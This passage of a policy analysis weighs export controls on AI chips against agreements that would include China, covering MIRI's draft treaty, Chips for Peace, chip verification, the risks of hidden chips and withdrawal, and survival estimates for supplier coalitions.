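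The nuclear and chemical precedents apply best to deliberate misuse, where it matters who has the technology. The Netherlands had reason to fear the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, but little reason to fear American ones. If the danger is that developers lose control of an AI system, an American company could cause it as easily as a Chinese one. A coalition against loss of control would therefore be hard to justify without limits on AI at home, whereas such limits would help a coalition against misuse but are not essential to it.

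Belfield's agreement would require such limits, because every participant would have to meet the common standard. When he wrote, an executive order required American developers to report large training runs and safety test results, which he treated as a first step. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. California passed a law that September requiring large developers to publish their safety plans, but it does not cap training. Congress has not passed binding limits either. Under Belfield's rule, the United States would probably not yet qualify to import advanced AI chips, most of which it gets from factories in Taiwan.

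## Excluding China or including it

Exclusionary controls deny China chips or chipmaking machines regardless of how Chinese developers would use them. Under an inclusive regime, China could buy some of this hardware if it accepted inspections and limits on AI development, and the United States would have to accept similar terms. The current controls are exclusionary, and inclusive regimes have only been proposed.

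### What each would require

Exclusion doesn't need China's consent, because an official can refuse an export licence today without trusting Beijing or inspecting any data centres. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. The hardware gap is large. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis that expected Huawei's computing capacity to equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

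Exclusion may slow Chinese labs, but a lead in hardware doesn't let anyone set safety rules for them, so they remain free to train whatever their computing power allows. The Decoder also reports that they are still close to the frontier, partly because they use smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

Including China would bind the largest group of AI developers outside the United States. Allied companies would regain sales, so their governments would have less reason to leave the coalition. Chinese companies could buy good foreign chips and would have less need for weaker domestic ones. This last advantage depends on Beijing, which kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell in 2026. A regime that includes China would therefore have to cover Chinese-made chips as well as imported ones.

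| | Exclusion | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Forgo Chinese sales every year | Sell on conditions, and stop if China breaks them |
| China | Has no obligations | Limits training, declares its chips and admits inspectors |
| United States | Keeps its own companies from selling | Accepts limits and inspections at home |
| Main temptation to defect | Allies gain by selling to China | China or the United States gains by training in secret, and allies gain by overlooking it |
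| China's reason to build substitutes | Strong | Weaker for companies, though Beijing may still want independence |
| If it collapses | China can buy hardware without conditions | China keeps the hardware it has imported and can use it without limits |

Including China would also change when allies lose sales. Suppose an ally in the cartel model forgoes sales of s = 0.5 every year under exclusion. If China were included but broke the rules and lost access one year in ten, the ally would forgo an average of only 0.05 a year. But in the year of the violation, it would have to give up the full 0.5 at short notice, while its companies pressed it to ignore the violation. An inclusive regime would still need a supplier coalition, though the coalition would rarely have to act.

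### The agreement MIRI drafted

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI is the most detailed proposal that includes China. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and other states with influence over AI development could join later. Developers could freely carry out training runs below 10²² operations, would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not go any higher. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, already exceeded that limit, taking about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

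Members would first have to find the existing chips. Owners would report their holdings, while police and intelligence agencies would search for unreported chips using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Each country would gather its chips into monitored data centres under its own control. Nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these centres. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

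A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, while 1,000 would need 29 days.

At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the data centres and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of banned research. Members would look for such research by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. A member with credible grounds for suspicion could demand an inspection within 24 hours.

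In a separate article, MIRI explains how members would treat countries that refused to join. Members would get supervised access to computing power, and wealthier members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would get no chips or chipmaking tools, and members would ban imports of their AI services. People from member states could not fund, equip or provide training for banned research anywhere. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. These threats would be credible against a small country with few chips, but carrying them out against a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

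MIRI argues that if China, the United States and its close allies all joined the same agreement, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. That seems right for now, and it is an advantage over excluding China, which may one day supply other countries if left out. But as a member, China would also be tempted to sell to outsiders. Its government would have to stop Huawei from doing so, just as the Dutch government now restricts ASML's exports.

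Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, and that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement. They therefore propose building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a looser arrangement in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also coordinate, for example through export controls on chips and cloud computing, to keep non-members from undercutting these rules.

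Chips for Peace would require much less of members than MIRI's agreement, since they would regulate frontier AI instead of halting it. The United States and its allies could also begin without China, because they already hold the main chokepoints. The drawback is that China would then face an entry test written by its rivals. If the founders kept raising the standard, or refused to admit China once it qualified, Chips for Peace would in practice exclude China, even if its purpose was safety. The offer of membership would be more believable if the standard were published and an outside body judged compliance.

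Members could also share benefits without shipping chips, by offering access to models or rented computing power that they could switch off if the recipient broke its promises. This is safer for the supplier, but less attractive to a government that wants to avoid depending on foreigners.

### Verification as a condition of access

Suppliers could instead sell China advanced chips only if the chips contained verification equipment. Yonadav Shavit described how this could work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. A verifier could then re-run samples of the declared training and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

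The verifier would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a data centre had secretly used 1% of its chips for a banned run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips. The check would fail if the owner could forge the fingerprints. Aarne and Petrie's design therefore puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a casing that resists tampering.

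Chips could also require a licence that expires. In a version RAND researchers proposed in 2024, a chip stops working or slows down unless it receives a new digital licence. This would give suppliers some control after delivery, which ordinary export controls don't provide.

China might see the same feature as a weapon. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, including remote shutdown, and Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door. A licensing system would openly add the remote shutdown that Beijing said it feared. The two governments could reduce the suspicion by publishing the design, letting both sides take apart randomly chosen chips, and requiring the same equipment in American data centres. They would still have to agree on who could refuse to renew a licence.

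### Chips that inspectors never see

The first serious objection to including China is that it could declare most of its chips and hide the rest. Random checks inside declared data centres cannot find undeclared ones. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 100,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, about 350 times MIRI's limit.

Supporters of inclusion reply that a hidden data centre of that size would need a lot of electricity, cooling equipment and staff, any of which could reveal it. Inspectors could also compare factory output and import records with the chips they had counted. This comparison would work better for foreign chips than for Chinese ones, since Chinese chipmakers could understate their yields and keep the surplus. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories as well as data centres, and China would presumably demand equivalent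 access to American companies' records. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

Smaller violations would be harder to find. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, could together complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. Slow connections between them would make the run take longer, but distributed training methods are improving. Developers could also disguise some training as ordinary use. Modern reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying problems and receiving scores, uses much of its computing power to generate attempts, which looks much like serving customers.

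Smugglers can move chips whether China is excluded or included, but under exclusion no inspector has a right to enter a Chinese data centre. Inclusion would give foreign governments more information about Chinese AI than they have now, but they might trust that information too much and relax their own precautions.

### Sudden withdrawal

China could also comply with an agreement for several years, import a large stock of chips and then leave. MIRI's agreement would require a departing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters and other assets useful for building superintelligence. After leaving, the former member would still face the penalties for pursuing superintelligence.

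A state that wanted to race would have little reason to honour that clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

AI developers could move faster than that. If a government seized a million H100s from a monitored data centre, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 29 days. A 30-day chip licence would expire too late to stop the run. A seven-day licence would limit it to about a quarter of that size, unless someone had found a way around the lock.

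The damage from withdrawal depends on how many extra chips China gained by being included. If China had a million chips of its own and imported another million under the agreement, it would leave with twice the computing power it would have had under exclusion. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that doubling is equivalent to about eight months of algorithmic progress. The agreement would need to have delayed dangerous development in China by more than that to make up for the extra chips. This comparison is rough, but it supports selling chips slowly at first and selling more only after inspections have worked. It also supports keeping restrictions on EUV machines, because a country that leaves the agreement with those machines can keep making more chips.

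### Whether pressure should come before trust

People who want an eventual agreement with China disagree about what to do first. Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first defends its lead in compute. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts export controls among the policies that preserve options for later. Anthropic gains commercially when its Chinese competitors are short of chips, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives, because a government with something to offer can usually get better terms.

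Critics reply that controls may make China unwilling to negotiate. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke it to respond in kind. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) lends this some support, quoting Chinese experts who see American calls for a slowdown as another attempt to contain China. Qi writes for a state newspaper, so the article is better evidence of how Chinese media present the issue than of what Chinese leaders privately believe.

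A Cold War case supports both sides. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate limits on them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when deployment began in 1983, but returned in 1985 and in 1987 signed a treaty eliminating this class of missile on both sides. The deployment probably helped produce the treaty, but it first ended the talks, and they succeeded only after a new Soviet leader took office. AI negotiators may not have the four years that passed between the walkout and the treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 81-fold in that time.

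NATO had also said from the start what it would trade. The chip controls come with no comparable offer to lift them in return for safety measures, so at present they put pressure on China without a stated way for it to end that pressure. Washington has relaxed controls in exchange for other things. It suspended the Affiliates Rule when China suspended restrictions on rare earths, and it allowed H200 sales in return for a 25% share of the revenue. Neither deal included limits on AI development.

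Some writers want to combine pressure with a clearer offer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing leads to bad outcomes. China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends conditional cooperation while the United States still leads, and that timing seems the most reasonable. The United States could keep the controls on chipmaking tools while publicly stating which inspections and limits China would have to accept to get better access to chips, and it would lose little if China refused.

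### Why the offer loses value, and why China may refuse it anyway

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an advocate of controls treats the allies' advantage in chipmaking as lasting only until China can make the technology itself. If China produced 1 unit of computing power a year and an agreement let it import 4 more, accepting would give it five times as much as refusing. That increase is equivalent to nearly 18 months of algorithmic progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If domestic production rose to 4 units, the same imports would only double China's supply, which is equivalent to less than eight months of progress.

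The leverage doesn't necessarily shrink every year. If foreign production grows as fast as China's, suppliers can increase their offer in proportion. The forecast that Huawei's capacity would fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's implies that American leverage over chips was still growing in 2026 and 2027. It will probably decline later, as Chinese lithography improves, and it will decline sooner if Beijing decides that it has enough computing power.

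An early offer could still fail, because China would have to trust the United States to keep the deal. Suppose access to foreign chips is worth 1 unit a year to China, and China would lose 3 units if the United States cut off supplies after Chinese chipmakers had lost customers to Nvidia. Accepting would then be worthwhile only if China put the chance of an American breach below 25% a year. American rules on the H20 chip changed twice in about four months, so a cautious Chinese official could easily put the risk higher.

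If Chinese leaders expect American leverage to decline, they may expect to get better terms by waiting. They may also consider limits on AI worse than a shortage of chips. The weak demand for H200s in 2026 suggests that offering chip access alone would win few concessions, though those chips were a generation behind Nvidia's best. Fear of losing control of AI could make Chinese leaders more willing to accept limits, because China would then benefit from American limits too.

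### What China says and what the two governments have agreed

Chinese officials support international AI governance but oppose American chip controls and calls to slow down. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on China and the United States to discuss globally applicable rules and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In September a ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have the central role, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and warned against an "iron curtain" around AI, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

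In September, Amodei proposed "worldwide pacing of the frontier" while still supporting chip controls. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", and an industry analyst said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). But the same week, China published a new edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in the article, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

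Common ground on the risks has not led to agreement on limits. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Washington has also been reluctant to accept limits. In September President Trump said he did not want new guardrails that might endanger American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

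Official talks have concentrated on narrower dangers.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First official AI dialogue, with no agreement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans should take part in major military decisions that use AI |

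The incident channel could help if a dangerous model escaped its developer's control, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would be a modest start on the confidence-building that MIRI's staged plan requires, but they would not show how many chips either country has.

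The Shenzhen meeting left the dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access three days before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). None of the announced agreements limits training or lets inspectors into data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

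## Setting the time needed against the time available

Any regime, with or without China, needs a group of suppliers willing to refuse sales for as long as the safety strategy requires. A short survival calculation can compare the time needed with the time available. The result is an illustration, not a forecast, because there have been too few technology embargoes to measure how often they fail.

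### Two rates for the coalition

If a coalition faces a constant hazard rate h, its chance of lasting T years is exp(−hT) and its average life is 1/h years. Cartels last five years on average, which gives the cartel rate of 0.2. The CoCom rate of 1/45, or about 0.022, is based on a single case, since that committee lasted 45 years.

| Rate | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels (0.2) | 67% | 14% | 0.2% |
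| CoCom (1/45) | 96% | 80% | 51% |

Over two years the choice of rate matters only moderately. Over 30 years it changes the answer about 200-fold.

The cartel rate has some independent support. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance of ending each year, or an annual rate of 0.19. Both estimates probably overstate the risk to export controls, which no antitrust authority can break up. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample of convicted cartels, breakups through cheating, outside competition or a member's confession occurred at an annual rate of about 0.05, which would give a 61% chance of lasting ten years. Without the confessions, the rate falls to about 0.02, close to CoCom's. A reasonable guess for a coalition of governments therefore lies between the two rows.

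### Adding China's own production

Denial also ends if China makes an adequate machine itself. If that risk is independent of the risk that the coalition breaks up, the chance that denial lasts is the chance that the allies stay together multiplied by the chance that China has not yet succeeded.

A constant rate would fit Chinese production badly, because the risk is close to zero next year and much higher in ten years. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes chokepoints as imposing costs at once but encouraging stockpiling, substitution and parallel industries over time. Levenstein and Suslow likewise found that outsiders become more likely to enter a cartel's market as time passes.

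If M is the number of years after which China has an even chance of having the machine in commercial use, the chance that it still lacks the machine after t years is 0.5 raised to the power (t/M)². Under this formula, the yearly risk that China gets the machine grows in proportion to time. The table sets M at 12 years for EUV machines and 8 years for DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, in line with the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

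| What China must still lack | Coalition's rate | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Zero (never breaks up) | 98% | 62% | 1% |
| EUV machines | CoCom | 94% | 49% | 0.7% |
| EUV machines | Cartels | 66% | 8% | Below 0.1% |
| DUV machines for 7 nm chips | Zero (never breaks up) | 96% | 34% | Below 0.1% |
| DUV machines for 7 nm chips | CoCom | 92% | 27% | Below 0.1% |
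| DUV machines for 7 nm chips | Cartels | 64% | 5% | Below 0.1% |

Even a coalition that never broke up would have only about a 1% chance of keeping EUV machines from China for 30 years. Chinese EUV production becomes a bigger yearly risk than a breakup after little more than two years if the coalition breaks up at the CoCom rate, and after about 21 years if it breaks up at the cartel rate. Diplomacy that makes the coalition more durable would therefore help a great deal if the coalition is fragile, but much less if it is already as durable as CoCom.

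The two risks are not independent. Very strict controls can speed up the target's own innovation, as in a game-theory model that Ansari cites, so tightening the coalition's rules could reduce M.

### When one refusal is enough

The calculation so far treats the coalition as a single unit, but its chances of holding depend on what each member sells. Suppose each of three supplier governments has an independent 70% chance of holding for five years, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.07 a year. If they sell interchangeable machines, all three must hold, which has a chance of 0.7³, or 34%. If each sells a different part that the buyer cannot do without, only one needs to hold, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%.

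These figures assume that each government decides independently. In practice one defection encourages more, as when other allies followed Britain in dropping the stricter CoCom controls on China. Governments may also respond to the same events. The next table keeps the 70% figure and changes how the decisions are linked.

| Link between the three governments | All three hold | At least one holds |
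|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 97% |
| Once any government leaves, each of those remaining has a 50% chance of following | 34% | 77% |
| Once any government leaves, the rest always follow | 34% | 34% |
| Shared conditions: an even chance that each holds with 90% or with 50% probability | 43% | 94% |

If denial depends on all three allies keeping their controls, the first defection ends it, and imitation by the others does no further damage. Imitation matters when a single ally's refusal would be enough, because one defection can lead the others to follow until none still refuses. A supply chain with several separate chokepoints can therefore look safer than it is.

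Two features of the chip coalition make this a practical concern. First, CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* counts 11 types of advanced tool in the American rules of October 2022 that had no foreign substitute. One government controls all 11 and could release them in a single deal with Beijing, so they are not 11 independent layers of protection. Second, Germany could in principle stop EUV production by withholding Zeiss's optics, but it is unlikely to act independently of the Netherlands. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, cites a Reuters report that the Dutch trade minister was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the MATCH Act.

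### Which strategies the estimate supports

The next table applies the two rates to the time each safety strategy needs. The requirements are simplified. For example, the row on terrorists and rogue states assumes that new defences take four years to build.

| Strategy | What has to last | Cartel rate | CoCom rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a lead for safety work, soon | Denial of EUV machines for 2 years | 66% | 94% |
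| Use a lead at an unknown time in the next 10 years | Denial of EUV machines until then | 40% | 78% |
| Keep chips from terrorists and rogue states | The coalition, for 4 years | 45% | 91% |
| Wait for verification hardware to spread | Denial of DUV machines for 5.5 to 8 years | 24% to 10% | 64% to 42% |
| Halt without China | Denial of EUV machines for 30 years | Below 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Halt with China as a member | The agreement, for 30 years | 0.2% | 51% |

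Deterrence is missing from the table because it could survive the end of chip controls, so the choice of rate hardly affects it.

At either rate, a plan to use a lead within two years has a better than even chance of working. Its chances are much less certain if nobody knows when the dangerous moment will come, because the allies have to maintain the controls while they wait.

The chance of keeping chips from terrorists looks good at the CoCom rate (91%) and slightly below 50% at the cartel rate. If Chinese factories begin exporting AI chips, Beijing will also have to refuse to sell to terrorists, and the 91% estimate will be too high.

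Allied chip controls will probably break down before verification hardware is ready at the cartel rate, and have roughly even odds of lasting long enough at the CoCom rate. If manufacturers could finish the hardware in 5.5 years instead of 8, the chance of the controls lasting that long would rise by 14 percentage points at the cartel rate and 22 at the CoCom rate.

A halt that excludes China fails at both rates. If China joins, the result depends almost entirely on the rate. The 51% is optimistic because CoCom's members were mostly allies facing a common enemy, whereas this agreement would have to hold between rivals.

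None of these figures accounts for algorithmic progress, which can make a chip shortage irrelevant even while the controls still work. They are therefore upper limits on how long any strategy that depends on scarce compute can last. The gap between the time needed and the time available is largest for a halt, because a halt has to last longest.

### Where the estimate is weakest

The CoCom rate is based on a single embargo that lasted 45 years, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average life of anywhere from 12 years to nearly 1,800. If the average were 12 years, the chance of controls lasting a decade would be 44% rather than 80%. Choosing CoCom also biases the estimated lifespan upward, because people study it partly for having lasted so long.

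The constant rate is also doubtful. If a cartel's risk of ending didn't change with age, the standard deviation of cartel lifetimes would equal their average. Levenstein and Suslow's case studies have an average of 14 years and a standard deviation of 19.6, which suggests a mixture of fragile cartels and very durable ones. Their later sample of convicted cartels has an average of 8.1 years and a standard deviation of only 5.8, which suggests that the risk rises with age. Some of that difference may come from short-lived cartels that the authorities never caught. But both patterns are plausible, because members often get better at bargaining with each other over time, which lowers the risk, while outsiders have more time to enter the market, which raises it.

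If the mixture is closer to the truth, the present coalition has better prospects than the cartel rate implies. Suppose half of all coalitions last one year on average and the other half last nine, so that the overall average is still five. A coalition that has already lasted three years then has a 31% chance of lasting another ten, compared with 14% at the constant rate, because nearly all the short-lived ones have already failed. The Dutch and Japanese controls reached the three-year mark in 2026.

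A control can also remain law without working. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the first industrial revolution and kept restrictions until the mid-nineteenth century. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as wholly unsuccessful in keeping the technology from rivals in America and continental Europe. A survival calculation based on the law alone would have counted those decades as a success.

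The same problem affects the chip coalition. The calculation counts the Dutch and Japanese controls as intact, but ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service tools in advanced Chinese plants. If exceptions and weak enforcement removed a tenth of a control's remaining effect each year, only 35% would be left after ten years, even if no government withdrew.

### What would change the estimate

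An open withdrawal would be the most informative event. Suppose someone in 2023 thought the cartel rate and the CoCom rate equally likely. The Dutch and Japanese controls have since held for a little over three years, which should raise their confidence in the CoCom rate to 64%. Another five years without a withdrawal would raise it to 81%, but a withdrawal now would cut it to 17%.

The Dutch response to the MATCH Act could provide such evidence. According to the Reuters report that Ma relays, the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce the act and would consider countermeasures with the EU. A dispute that went no further would be little evidence of how long the controls will last, since CoCom survived a similar quarrel over the Siberian pipeline. Dutch approval of more DUV machine sales to China would be strong evidence for a higher rate. Japan's next decisions would then show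 whether defection spreads.

Faster Chinese production could matter as much. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that forecast from the bank UBS, which also thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. UBS's forecast is for producing DUV machines, while the AI Futures Project's later dates are for using them to make 7 nm chips at scale. If M for DUV machines were four years instead of eight, the chance of denying them to China for 5.5 years would fall from 64% to 24% at the CoCom rate. Switching to the cartel rate instead would have the same effect.

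Announcements of new machines should change the estimate much less. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), recalls the excitement over an earlier Chinese DUV machine but has yet to hear of its use in mass production. The AI Futures Project recommends watching whether chipmakers such as SMIC install domestic machines and use them to make real chips. Chip output is another useful measure. If Huawei's capacity grew relative to Nvidia's by 2027, instead of shrinking as forecast, and did so without relying on imported parts or stockpiles, M would probably be shorter than the table assumes.
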